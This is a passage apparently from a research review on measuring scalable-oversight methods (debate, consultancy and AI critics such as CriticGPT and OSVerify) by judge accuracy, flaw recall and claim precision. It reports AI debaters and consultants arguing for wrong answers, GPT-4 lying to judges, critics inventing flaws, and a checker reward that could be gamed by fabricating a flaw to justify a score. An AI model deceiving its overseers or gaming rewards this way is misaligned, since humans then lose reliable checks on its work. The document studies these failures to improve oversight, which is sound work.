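| Changed from right to wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Of the 53 judges who were right after the debate, 34 were already right before it and only 19 changed their minds. Final accuracy counts all 53 as successes for the debate. The table also shows that consultancy was more persuasive than debate. It moved a larger share of judges both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and it left them much more confident, but they were no more accurate.

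The size of debate's apparent benefit depends on the comparison, because the two groups started at different levels of accuracy. Judges who saw a debate ended up 9 percentage points more accurate than those who had a consultancy, but the difference between the two groups' changes in accuracy was 19 points. Even after the debate, judges weren't clearly better than chance. They got 53 of 92 answers right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The evidence that debate helped is that many judges switched from a wrong answer to the right one, while few switched the other way.

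Final accuracy would also depend on which judges the researchers recruited. Judges who began with the correct general belief (for example, that supersonic aircraft exist) were right 62% of the time before the debate and 70% after it. Those who began with the wrong belief gained more, rising from 20% to 44%, but still did worse than random guessing.

A short formula separates prior knowledge from the effect of the debate. Write *p* for the share of judges who are right beforehand, *c* for the share of wrong judges whom the debate corrects, and *m* for the share of right judges whom it misleads. Then:

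accuracy afterward = *p* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*) × *c*

Debate corrected 35% of the human judges who started out wrong and misled 11% of those who started out right. At these rates, debate raises accuracy only if fewer than about 77% of judges are right to begin with. If 85% are right at the start, accuracy would fall to 81%, because there are many more judges to mislead than to correct.

Carro and colleagues' AI judges often started at about that level, probably because their training data included the relevant facts. After debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most other models did not change significantly. A high starting point leaves little room for improvement, but it can't explain a fall as large as Gemma's, so Gemma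 must have been easily misled.

Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold either a correct or an incorrect belief about each topic. This lowered average starting accuracy to about 50%, but debate still had mixed effects. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly, by 7 and 10 points, while three other commercial models barely changed. These results are hard to interpret because the judges may have been obeying the instruction to hold a belief rather than weighing the arguments.

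### Narrowing the options

Debate can also raise accuracy by narrowing the answers the judge considers. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. Weak AI judges were right 19.6% of the time without help and 49.2% after a debate, an apparent gain of almost 30 points.

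However, the unaided judges had to choose from all the options, while the debates covered only two. A judge who ignored every argument and tossed a coin between those two answers would get 50%. The arguments may have added nothing on average.

Jiang and colleagues compared debate with their own method, in which the two models look for the source of their disagreement and can change their answers. Their method raised the weak judges' accuracy to 62.1%. When they varied the judge's strength with one pair of models, their method beat debate by an average of 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but debate was about 3 points better with stronger ones. Stronger judges seem able to learn something from a debate that weaker judges can't follow. An accuracy figure for debate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how strong the judge was.

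### What the score leaves out

Judge accuracy does not measure whether anyone identified a flaw. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. Half were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those 12, the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. These debaters would have done well on flaw recall, but their debates still counted as failures.

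Human judges also overlook good arguments. Michael and colleagues found that in 38% of the debates their judges got wrong, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence, and some debates had both problems. Judge accuracy doesn't distinguish between these failures, even though the first calls for better judges and the second for better debaters.

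A judge can also reach the right answer for a bad reason. Human judges of GPT-4's consultancies were most accurate when GPT-4 was defending the wrong answer, perhaps because it lied so clumsily that they could tell. Their accuracy in those cases is weak evidence of how they would do against a better liar.

AI models are trained to be honest, so a debater assigned a wrong answer will sometimes concede. Khan and colleagues describe an extreme case in which this happens every time. Judges would then reach 100% accuracy without evaluating any evidence, and the method would be useless on questions where the debaters themselves don't know the answer. They therefore advise researchers to improve debaters by rewarding them for winning from either side, not for making the judge more accurate.

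The official answers used to score judges can be doubtful. Michael and colleagues asked debaters afterward how sound these answers were, and the debaters considered 10% of them completely arguable and another 3% probably or definitely wrong. The researchers estimated from this that a judge could expect to reach at most about 92.5% accuracy. They told judges to identify the answer that the question's author had marked as correct, which is not always the true one.

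Open-ended work is harder to score this way. A judge may rightly reject a program after hearing about one of its bugs, and the programmer will learn nothing about the others. If the judge must choose between two buggy programs, the experimenters need to know beforehand which is worse. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes this as an open problem for training, because researchers have done little work on how a judge should choose between two wrong answers so that the model improves.

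Experimenters could ask many closed questions about the program, such as whether it handles an empty file correctly. But to choose those questions well, they would need a good idea of where the bugs are, so they would still have to make a list of flaws.

### The case for scoring verdicts

For questions with known answers, judge accuracy avoids most of the problems in the previous section. Experimenters need only the right answer to each question, which many existing tests supply. They don't have to find every flaw, match claims to a list or decide whether a complaint about an error message is a nitpick. Two research teams will also score the same verdicts the same way, which is not true of claim precision.

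Accuracy also measures the decision that oversight is supposed to improve, such as whether to run a program, publish a report or reward a model for its answer. If a critic finds ten real bugs but the judge doesn't understand the criticisms and accepts the program anyway, the criticisms haven't prevented any harm.

Judge accuracy also captures harm caused by the help. If a critic invents a convincing bug in a sound program and the judge rejects the program because of it, the judge's accuracy falls but flaw recall doesn't change.

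## From a list of flaws to a verdict

When a critic invents bugs, the harm to a judge's accuracy depends on how many it invents and how often the judge believes them. A simple model of a judge shows what an experimenter needs to know, besides flaw recall, to predict the judge's accuracy from a critic's claims.

### A model of the judge

Suppose a judge reads an answer along with a critic's claims about it, and rejects the answer if at least one claim seems right. Each flawed answer has exactly one serious flaw. The critic also makes some false claims, which are either hallucinated flaws or nitpicks that it presents as serious. Four numbers describe the critic and the judge:

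- *r* is the chance that the critic names the flaw in a flawed answer, so it is the critic's flaw recall.
- *m* is the average number of false claims per answer, whether the answer is sound or flawed.
- *a* is the chance that the judge believes a true claim.
- *b* is the chance that the judge believes a false claim.

(These letters had other meanings in the earlier formulas.)

The model uses an average for false claims because nobody can list all the false things a critic might say. *Free-response operator characteristic models for visual search* (2007) describes the same difficulty in studying people who search images for targets. A researcher can count the searchers' false alarms per image but can't calculate the probability of a false alarm, because a free search has no separate trials.

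Some answers will receive more false claims than others. In the model, the number per answer follows a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If the average is *x*, the chance that an answer receives no false claims is exp(−*x*), which is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power −*x*. With an average of two false claims per answer, about 14% of answers will receive none.

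The judge believes an average of *m* × *b* false claims per answer, so the chance of believing none is exp(−*mb*). The judge accepts a sound answer only in that case, which gives:

false rejection rate = 1 − exp(−*mb*)

The judge accepts a flawed answer if no claim about it is convincing, true or false. The chance that the critic names the real flaw and the judge believes it is *r* × *a*. Therefore:

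share of flawed answers rejected = 1 − (1 − *ra*) × exp(−*mb*)

Judge accuracy combines these two rates according to the base rate. If half the answers are flawed, it simplifies to:

accuracy = ½ × (1 + *ra* × exp(−*mb*))

A critique experiment can measure *r* and *m*, but grading the critic's claims can't measure *a* and *b*, because they are properties of the judge.

### Two invented critics

Here is an example with made-up numbers. A terse critic names 60% of flaws and makes one false claim for every five answers (*r* = 0.6, *m* = 0.2). A thorough critic names 90% of flaws and makes two false claims per answer (*r* = 0.9, *m* = 2). Half the answers are flawed, and the judge believes 90% of true claims. The results depend on how many false claims the judge believes:

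| Critic | False claims believed | Flawed answers rejected | Sound answers rejected | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 5% | 54% | 1% | 77% |
| Thorough | 5% | 83% | 10% | 87% |
| Terse | 20% | 56% | 4% | 76% |
| Thorough | 20% | 87% | 33% | 77% |
| Terse | 50% | 58% | 10% | 74% |
| Thorough | 50% | 93% | 63% | 65% |

The critics behave the same way throughout. A judge who is hard to fool does about 10 points better with the thorough critic, while a gullible judge does about 10 points better with the terse critic. The two critics are equally useful to a judge who believes about 23% of false claims.

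The base rate matters just as much. Suppose the judge believes 20% of false claims, but only 10% of the answers are flawed. Accuracy is then 92% with the terse critic and 69% with the thorough one. Accepting every answer unread would score 90%, so the judge would do better to ignore the thorough critic. At this base rate, the thorough critic is better than the terse one only if the judge believes fewer than about 2% of false claims.

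Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, consider the opposite situation, in which AI systems produce many attempts at a hard mathematics problem and few are valid. A judge could score well by rejecting everything, so they aim to reject as many invalid attempts as possible while keeping the false rejection rate below a fixed limit. They also give a formula for how many attempts a human expert must read for each valid one that gets through.

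Suppose 10% of the attempts are sound and the judge still believes 20% of false claims. The judge's accuracy would be 85% with the thorough critic and 60% with the terse one. An expert reading the attempts the judge accepted would have to read 2.7 for each sound one with the thorough critic and 5.1 with the terse one. But the judge would reject 33% of the sound attempts with the thorough critic and 4% with the terse one. Only the terse critic would meet a 5% limit on these rejections, one of the limits Nie and colleagues used.

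McAleese and colleagues faced this choice with CriticGPT. They could set its search procedure to average two, three, four or five comments per critique, but they did not know which setting would help human raters most. An ideal test would collect ratings and train a model separately at each setting, which they considered too expensive. A cheaper first step would be to show raters claims already known to be true or false and record how many of each kind they believe, which would give estimates of *a* and *b*.

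Nie and colleagues ran a similar test on research-level mathematics with an AI judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the judge scored 0.68 at telling valid solutions from invalid ones. It scored 0.90 at telling serious errors from false or minor ones when it checked one proposed error at a time. This is encouraging for critique because it suggests that a judge can often assess a specific claim even when the whole answer is too hard to assess.

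### Why claim precision is not enough

Claim precision at least counts false claims, but a critic with higher precision can still leave the judge less accurate. For every 100 answers, half of them flawed, the terse critic makes 30 true claims and 20 false ones, a precision of 60%, while the thorough critic makes 45 true claims and 200 false ones, a precision of 18%. The terse critic also has the higher F-score, a common way of combining precision and recall. Yet a judge who believes only 5% of false claims is more accurate with the thorough critic.

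Precision also leaves out how the false claims are distributed across answers. Suppose a critic makes 100 false claims about 50 sound answers. Its precision is the same whether it makes ten claims about each of ten answers or two claims about every answer. But a judge who believes every claim would reject 10 sound answers in the first case and all 50 in the second. A judge who believes 20% of false claims would reject about 9 in the first case and 18 in the second.

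False claims about flawed answers, by contrast, raise the judge's accuracy by giving the judge another reason to reject, even though they lower the critic's precision. With the thorough critic, the judge in the table who believes half of all false claims rejects 93% of flawed answers, although the critic named the flaw in only 90% of them. For about 12% of the flawed answers, the judge rejects only because of a false claim.

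The share of sound answers that receive at least one false claim from the critic would be a more useful figure than precision. Experimenters can measure it only if the test includes sound answers.

### From a verdict back to a list

Judge accuracy is an equally poor measure of flaw recall. If a critic reports only one of a program's five serious flaws, its recall is 20%, but the judge can still correctly reject the program. A judge who ignores the critic and tosses a coin will reject about half of the flawed programs.

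The model gives rough bounds on what can be inferred from each number. Suppose half the answers are flawed and the judge's only evidence is the critic's claims. A critic with 80% recall could then lead to any accuracy between 50% and 90%. The judge would reach 90% by believing every true claim and no false ones, but would score 50% by ignoring the critic, or close to 50% by rejecting nearly every answer. Conversely, if the judge has 80% accuracy, the critic's recall could be anywhere from 60% to 100%.

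If one method catches 80% of bugs and another leads judges to the right verdict 80% of the time, we can't tell from these figures which method helps more. Even the 60% minimum no longer holds if the judge can find some flaws without help.

### How much the assumptions matter

Flawed answers often have more than one serious flaw. If each has two, and the critic has an independent chance of naming each flaw, the judge rejects a share of flawed answers equal to 1 − (1 − *ra*)² × exp(−*mb*). For a judge who believes 20% of false claims, accuracy is then 88% with the terse critic and 82% with the thorough one, whereas the thorough critic was slightly ahead with one flaw per answer. The second flaw helps the terse critic more because the thorough critic would usually name a flaw even if there were only one. The gain will be smaller if the flaws are so alike that a critic who misses one tends to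 miss the other.

The judge in the model also finds no flaws without a critic. Suppose instead that the judge would notice half the flaws unaided, would never reject a sound answer unaided, and still believes 20% of false claims. Its accuracy would be 75% without help, 87% with the terse critic and 80% with the thorough one. The thorough critic still names more flaws, but the judge would have noticed many of them anyway, and the critic's false claims still lead the judge to reject as many sound answers as before.

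A judge's trust is also unlikely to stay the same as the list of claims grows. People may skim a long list, or become more sceptical of a critic that has been wrong before. Either reaction protects sound answers, but usually also makes the judge doubt more true claims.

The table leaves out this drawback, because belief in true claims stays at 90% in every row. Suppose the judge becomes more sceptical without getting better at telling true claims from false ones. A standard model of such decisions assumes that the apparent strength of true and false claims follows two overlapping bell curves. Under that model, a judge who cuts belief in false claims from 20% to 5% also cuts belief in true claims from 90% to about 68%. Accuracy then rises from 77% to only 78% with the thorough critic, and falls from 76% to 70% with the terse critic. To reach the 87% in the table, the judge would have to become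 better at checking claims.

Another questionable assumption is that mistakes in repeated checks are independent. Suppose an AI judge checks each solution 16 times and rejects it if any check finds it invalid, and each check has a 3% chance of finding a valid solution invalid. The judge will reject 39% of valid solutions if its mistakes are independent, but only 3% if it makes the same mistakes in every check.

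Nie and colleagues tested this rule with 16 checks and two AI models. On problems from the Putnam mathematics competition and on research-level problems, the rule rejected more than 10% of valid solutions with both models. On a third set of problems, the rule with GPT-5-mini rejected no valid solutions and 83% of invalid ones. How quickly false alarms build up depends on both the judge and the problems, so experimenters have to measure it.

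### Marks and decisions in medical imaging

Radiologists have studied a similar problem for decades. A radiologist marks suspicious spots on a scan and also decides whether the patient needs more tests. The marks resemble a critic's claims, and the decision resembles a verdict.

Dev Chakraborty introduced the radiological search model in 2006. *Chapter 6 The radiological search model (RSM)* describes a radiologist who first notices suspicious regions, then looks at each one closely and marks those that seem suspicious enough. The number of healthy regions noticed follows a Poisson distribution, and the radiologist has a fixed chance of noticing each lesion, or patch of disease. For patients with a single lesion, *Chapter 7 ROC predictions of the RSM* derives formulas that match the ones above. The main difference is that the radiologist both finds the suspicious regions and judges them, whereas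 in critique the critic finds possible flaws and a separate judge decides whether they are real.

The search model also links the number of lesions found to the number of false alarms. *Chapter 6* compares a radiologist to someone looking at the sky. Nobody mistakes anything else for the sun, but a person searching for a faint star may miss it and think they see it in several wrong places. If the same is true of critics, subtle flaws will lower *r* and raise *m*, and a critic tested on obvious bugs will look better on both measures than it would on difficult work.

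*Chapter 7* acknowledges that the model leaves out "satisfaction of search" effects, in which a radiologist's marks on different parts of a scan influence one another. Something similar may happen with a judge who stops reading after the first convincing claim. If one convincing claim is enough for the judge to reject, stopping early would not change the verdict, but the judge would never consider the remaining flaws.

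To turn a radiologist's marks into a decision about the patient, researchers usually take the highest rating as the patient's score. If a radiologist marks three spots and rates their suspiciousness at 20, 45 and 80 out of 100, the patient's score is 80. Anyone whose score exceeds a chosen threshold needs more tests, just as the model's judge rejects an answer because of a single convincing claim. *Using a constrained formulation based on probability summation* (Swensson, King and colleagues, 2000) allows for the possibility that the most suspicious spot on a sick patient's scan is not the disease, in which case the radiologist would be right to order more tests, but for the wrong reason.

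Free-response ROC analysis evaluates a radiologist's individual marks by plotting the share of lesions marked against the average number of false marks per case, for every possible threshold. *Chapter 33 The FROC should not be used to measure performance* argues against comparing radiologists by the area under this curve, because the number of false marks has no upper limit and radiologists get no direct credit for leaving a healthy scan unmarked.

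The area under the curve is zero for both a perfect radiologist and the worst possible one. The perfect radiologist marks every lesion and nothing else, so the curve is a vertical line. The worst makes only false marks, so the curve is flat along the bottom of the plot. The chapter recommends replacing false marks per case with the share of healthy cases that have a false mark. The perfect radiologist then scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Critique experiments could make the same change by counting how many sound answers receive a false claim.

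Some direct evidence also suggests that the two kinds of measure can behave differently. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, radiologists read the same kind of breast scans three times, with no limit on how many women they could call back for more tests, a 15% limit, and a 10% limit. The share of women with cancer they called back and the share of healthy women they cleared both changed significantly between conditions. The share of lesions they located did not show a statistically significant change, though it may still have changed.

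### Computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection is probably medicine's closest equivalent to a large-scale test of critics. The software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram (a breast X-ray), and a radiologist decides whether to call the woman back. American regulators approved it in 1998 after promising results on collections of test images. It was later used for almost three quarters of screening mammograms in the United States, according to NEJM Clinician.

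The same article summarises an analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, 25 of which used the software. Radiologists at centres that adopted it did not detect a larger share of cancers, but they called back more healthy women. The share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from 91.9% to 91.4%.

That is about five more needless callbacks for every 1,000 healthy women screened. There were only about five cancers per 1,000 mammograms, so even a large improvement in finding them could not have offset the effect of the extra callbacks on overall accuracy. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because missing a cancer is much worse than an unnecessary test, but the software does not seem to have reduced missed cancers either.

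Lehman, Wellman and Buist (2015) studied later, digital mammograms in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. The study covered more than 625,000 mammograms read by 271 radiologists, and the software did not improve any measure of accuracy, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015).

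These studies compared ordinary medical practice with and without the software, so other differences between centres may have affected the results. The software also marked spots without explaining why they looked suspicious. A language model gives reasons, which may make its false claims either easier to dismiss or more convincing.

The benefit also depends on what the software replaces. In England, two radiologists often read each mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* describes a trial of 31,057 women, randomly assigned to have their scans read by two people, by one person with the software, or both ways. One person with the software found about as many cancers as two people did. Software that adds little to one radiologist's accuracy might still save a second radiologist's time.

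## When the verdict is right and the stated flaw is wrong

In the previous section's model, a judge sometimes rejects a flawed answer only because of a false claim about it, and this counts as a success when measuring judge accuracy. Many AI checkers give a reason with each verdict, so researchers can measure how often a correct verdict comes with a wrong reason.

### Auditing the reasons

Mahmud tested twelve models on hardware designs, and they correctly rejected a flawed design 1,309 times. Mahmud gave two AI graders from different companies the reason for each rejection, along with the design, a correct version of it and the output of the failed test. The graders decided whether the reason named the real defect, named a defect that didn't exist, or was too vague to tell. A third model settled disagreements, and a person checked every reason graded as false.

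The models named the real defect in 94% of cases, but some did much worse. Of the flawed designs, Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% but correctly explained the flaw in only 41%. It would therefore score much higher in an experiment that counted correct verdicts than in one that counted correctly identified flaws. GPT-4.1 rejected one design with a faulty reset, but blamed a piece of code that the language allows and never mentioned the reset.

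A checker can also name the right flaw and give the wrong verdict. The models Mahmud tested normally had to state their verdict before their reason. Gemma 4 approved a design that was supposed to compute the logical operation XNOR, then explained that the design computed XOR and was therefore buggy. Models contradicted their own verdicts like this in 15 responses. When they had to write the reason first, they got all 15 verdicts right.

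*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) studied AI models that look for security bugs. In one example, a program uses memory after freeing it. The model correctly reported this type of bug but attributed it to a function that only removes an entry from an index, because an outdated comment suggested that the function did more. The real bug was a few lines down, where the program frees the memory holding a name and then writes the name to a log. A programmer who trusted the explanation would have fixed the wrong line.

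Hu and colleagues had six models record their reasoning in a fixed format, so that a program could check much of it against the code. The reasoning contained errors about as often when the verdict was correct as when it was incorrect. For example, the sequence of memory operations was wrong in 39% of the records in each group.

The models may have found the task too hard. In a preliminary test, four models gave the right verdict on 46% to 60% of functions, where guessing would give about 50%. If a model is close to guessing, many of its correct verdicts are luck, and we have little reason to expect good explanations for them. Mahmud's best reviewers judged 97% of designs correctly and nearly always gave the right reason. High accuracy is therefore some evidence of good reasons, at least for models not trained on verdicts alone.

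### Rewarding a checker for its reasons

DeepSeek ran into this problem when it trained a model to check mathematical proofs (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). The checker summarised the problems it found in a proof and then gave a score. A complete and rigorous proof should get 1, a generally sound one with minor errors or omitted details 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw 0. Experts had scored the training proofs by the same rules, and the checker's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and theirs.

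This reward ignored the summary. If the experts gave a proof 0, the checker could earn the full reward by also giving it 0 and inventing a flaw to justify the score.

Shao and colleagues' solution was to train a second checker to review the first one's reports, which they call meta-verification. It gives a report 0 if all the flaws it describes are false, and 0.5 if only some of them are. A report gets 1 if every stated flaw is real, the wording is accurate and the score fits the flaws. The researchers then multiplied the original reward by this quality grade. Here is what the first checker would earn for various reports on a proof with three fatal flaws, which the experts scored 0:

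| Report | Reward for the score | Quality grade | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores it 0, describes one invented flaw | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scores it 0, describes one real and one invented flaw | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scores it 0, describes one of the three real flaws | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scores it 0, describes all three real flaws | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scores it 1, describes no flaws | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the new reward, the average quality grade on a separate set of proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The checker's accuracy at predicting the experts' scores stayed the same, so a researcher who looked only at verdicts would have seen no improvement.

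However, the second checker supplied both the training reward and the final grades, so the first checker may partly have learned to write reports that the second one grades highly. The grade is also closer to claim precision than to flaw recall. As the table shows, a report that misses two of three flaws can get full marks. A report that lists no errors gets a quality grade of 1 even if the proof has obvious ones, and only the reward for the score penalises it.

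Checkers of AI-generated images have the same weakness. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) notes that a reward based only on the verdict does not depend on whether the critique is correct. It has the checker mark faults with boxes instead of describing them in words, so that a fixed rule can score them.

Shao and colleagues also used meta-verification to label new proofs. They generated many reports on each proof and had the second checker vote on every report that claimed a flaw. If the vote confirmed enough of the reports with the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no report contained a confirmed flaw, the proof received a 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

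### From checked errors to a verdict

Nie and colleagues turned a similar idea into a complete method for filtering AI-written mathematics, called OSVerify. It works as follows:

1. A model splits the solution into two parts and each part into two more. With the whole solution, this gives up to seven pieces of text.
2. For each piece, an "error proposer" lists possible errors and explains why each would invalidate the solution. It can see the whole solution but concentrates on that piece.
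3. A "validator" considers each proposed error separately and labels it not real, minor or substantial. It does this 16 times per error.
4. Each error's score is the share of its labels that are "substantial". The solution's score is the score of its most credible error, or zero if the proposer found none.
5. OSVerify rejects the solution if its score reaches a chosen threshold.

Suppose the proposer finds three possible errors, and the validator calls them substantial in 1, 4 and 13 out of 16 tries, respectively. The solution's score is the highest of these rates, 13 out of 16, or 81%. Ten more possible errors that the validator mostly dismisses would not change the score.

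Repeating the check protects valid solutions from random mistakes by the validator. If the validator had an independent 20% chance of calling a false error substantial on each check, that error would get 12 or more votes out of 16 only about three times in a million. Repetition doesn't protect against a false error that the validator calls substantial every time.

Nie and colleagues separated the two jobs because they expected checking a specific error to be easier than searching a whole solution for one. Their evidence is the AUROC scores in the previous section, 0.68 for judging whole solutions and 0.90 for judging single errors. This means that a randomly chosen invalid solution gets a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen valid one 68% of the time, while a randomly chosen substantial error ranks above a minor or false one 90% of the time.

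The comparison is suggestive, but the two tests used different items and different labels. People labelled the solutions as valid or invalid, while another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which errors were substantial. The list of errors may also have included many that were easy to dismiss, and the 0.90 figure excludes errors that the proposer never found.

### Testing the whole method

Results for the complete method do count those missed errors. Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with a simpler method, voting, in which the same model judges the whole solution 16 times and the share of votes to reject is the score. Both methods could use any threshold that rejected at most 5% of the valid solutions. The table gives the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected when built on gpt-oss-120b:

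| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

Putnam100 has 108 solutions to problems from the Putnam, an American university competition. Hard2Verify also uses competition problems, while FirstProof-Eval uses research-level ones.

Nie and colleagues trained the validator on 1,687 proposed errors, rewarding it for labelling them correctly. About 60% of these came from other Putnam solutions, which may be why the training helped most on Putnam100. On Hard2Verify, the untrained validator already confirmed almost every substantial error the proposer found, so training could not help much.

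The researchers picked the thresholds using the same solutions they tested the methods on, which makes every method look somewhat better than it would in practice. When they instead set the thresholds using 100 other valid Putnam solutions, OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions in Putnam100 and 2 of the 50 valid ones. Voting rejected none because no available threshold was safe enough.

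All of these figures count the rejection of an invalid solution as a success, even if the error behind it isn't real.

In the paper by Nie and colleagues, a "positive" is a valid solution, so a "false negative" is a valid solution that is rejected, and the "true negative rate" is the share of invalid solutions rejected. Mahmud uses the opposite convention. Nie and colleagues also use "positive" in a second sense when they describe the validator's training, where it means a substantial error.

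### Reviews per valid solution

OSVerify is meant to save experts' time, and Nie and colleagues give a formula for how much reading remains. Write *v* for the share of solutions that are valid, *t* for the share of invalid solutions that the filter rejects and *f* for its false rejection rate. Among all solutions, a share *v*(1 − *f*) are valid and get through, and a share (1 − *v*)(1 − *t*) are invalid and get through. An expert has to read both kinds. Dividing the total by the valid share gives:

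reviews per valid solution found = 1 + (1 − *v*)(1 − *t*) ÷ (*v*(1 − *f*))

The 1 is the valid solution itself, and the rest is the number of invalid solutions the expert reads for each valid one. With the Putnam100 rejection rates and a false rejection rate of 5%, the formula gives these results:

| Filter | Reviews if 10% are valid | Reviews if 1% are valid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 |
| Voting | 6.8 | 65 |
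| OSVerify | 3.8 | 32 |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 2.0 | 12 |

A good filter saves more reading when valid solutions are rarer. But the formula alone would be a poor target. A filter that rejected every invalid solution and 90% of the valid ones would score a perfect 1.0, because the expert would never read an invalid solution. Nie and colleagues therefore limit the false rejection rate separately.

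### Flaws that the annotators missed

All of these measurements depend on people having labelled the solutions correctly, but Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found that the labels were often wrong. Like the 16-check rule in the previous section, pessimistic verification rejects a proof if any of several checks finds an error. Huang and colleagues' preferred version first checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and stops as soon as it finds an error. Unlike OSVerify, it has no separate step to confirm the error.

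They tested it on IMO-GradingBench, a collection of olympiad-level solutions graded by people. The method appeared to reject many correct proofs, so the researchers read the errors that the models had reported in some of these cases:

| Model | Critical error that the graders missed | Minor error | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
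| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

For the first three models, 27 of the 50 apparent false rejections were correct, and only 8 were baseless. Qwen is a much smaller model, and almost all of its apparent false rejections were baseless. A "hallucinated" flaw may therefore be a real one that the labels missed if a strong model reported it, but probably isn't if a weak model did.

Such a mistake lowers a checker's judge accuracy, because the experimenters mark its verdict as wrong, and its claim precision, because they treat the flaw it found as invented.

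Grading errors can make a verifier's false rejection rate look much higher than it is. With pessimistic verification, GPT-5-mini rejected 15% of the proofs that graders had marked as correct. If half of those rejections were right, as in the sample that Huang and colleagues read, its actual false rejection rate was about 8%.

This correction somewhat favors the method. Huang and colleagues reviewed only cases in which their method seemed to have rejected a correct proof, so the review could make the method look better but not worse. Some proofs that both the graders and the models accepted may also contain errors.

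Nie and colleagues rechecked every solution in Hard2Verify, including those labelled invalid. They moved 5 of the 42 "valid" solutions to the invalid group, and a human expert independently confirmed the changes. One of the five claims that cutting a rectangle into smaller rectangles so that no three share a corner always produces parallel strips. A wide rectangle on top of two squares is a counterexample, since the cut between the squares stops halfway up.

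Under the original labels, a perfect checker would have rejected 5 of 42 "valid" solutions, a false rejection rate of 12%, which is above even the loosest limit that Nie and colleagues used, 10%. Labelling mistakes can also damage training. The researchers taught their validator that no proposed error in a solution labelled valid is substantial, so each flawed solution with that label could teach it to dismiss a real error.

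Labels can also mark correct work as flawed. Mahmud found six "buggy" hardware designs that had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulation. Until they were removed, these designs accounted for 59 of the twelve models' 118 apparent false acceptances. A measure of flaw recall would also have counted the nonexistent bugs as ones the models missed.

### Serious enough to reject

OSVerify uses an explicit rule to turn claims into a verdict, so anyone who doubts a rejection can look up the claimed error behind it and dispute that error. With sixteen votes on the whole solution, there is nothing that specific to dispute. The explicit rule also makes it easier to connect flaw quality to verdict quality, because the experimenters know which claim led to each rejection.

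The rule only works if people agree on what "substantial" means. Nie and colleagues had to give the validator different instructions for each set of problems. Suppose a proof relies on an intermediate result and sketches a sensible way to prove it, but leaves out a difficult part of the argument. The Hard2Verify instructions require a rigorous olympiad solution, so the gap is substantial and the proof fails. Under the FirstProof-Eval instructions, which allow an expert's sketch, the same gap is minor and the proof passes, even if the proposer describes the gap in the same words.

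Standards can conflict within a single experiment. Huang and colleagues counted an IMO-GradingBench solution as correct only if it had earned all 7 points, but told the models to pass a solution with only minor, easily fixed issues. A model that followed these instructions and passed a solution that had lost one point for a small slip would be marked as having accepted a flawed proof. Agreement may be even harder outside mathematics. In Kim and colleagues' study of peer review, scientists agreed much more often on whether a criticism was correct than on whether it was significant.

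Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify, with stronger models, on 11 papers in which OpenAI claimed to have solved major mathematical problems. It found mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions held once the mistakes were corrected. A judge should therefore have rejected every paper if asked whether the proofs were correct as written, but accepted every paper if asked whether the main results were true.

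## How the precision and recall trade-off changes rankings

A critic usually has stronger evidence for some possible flaws than for others. If it reports only the best-supported ones, most of its claims will be right, but it will miss flaws. Reporting weaker ones too catches more flaws but adds mistakes. In their work on CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented bugs more often were also more likely to catch real ones.

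A critic's operating point is the setting that determines how readily it raises a claim. In a talk about OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz called the number of issues to report the "most basic knob". When a user tells GPT-5 to list every possible issue in a code change, its recall is high but its precision is low. Asking only for serious bugs that the developer would surely fix raises precision and lowers recall.

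A critic's precision and recall depend on its settings, such as its prompt, as well as on the underlying model. If one critic has 60% recall and 60% precision, and another has 90% recall and 18% precision, they could be different models or the same model with different prompts.

### CriticGPT's length bonus

McAleese and colleagues gave CriticGPT an adjustable setting through a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. Each CriticGPT critique contains highlights, which are passages quoted from the answer, and a comment on each one. The search also uses a reward model, which predicts how highly contractors would rate a critique. It works as follows:

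1. The program forces CriticGPT to start with a highlight, so it has to choose a passage to criticise. CriticGPT writes four versions.
2. The reward model scores the new versions, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the end marker from both and forces another highlight. CriticGPT continues each one in four ways, producing eight longer critiques.
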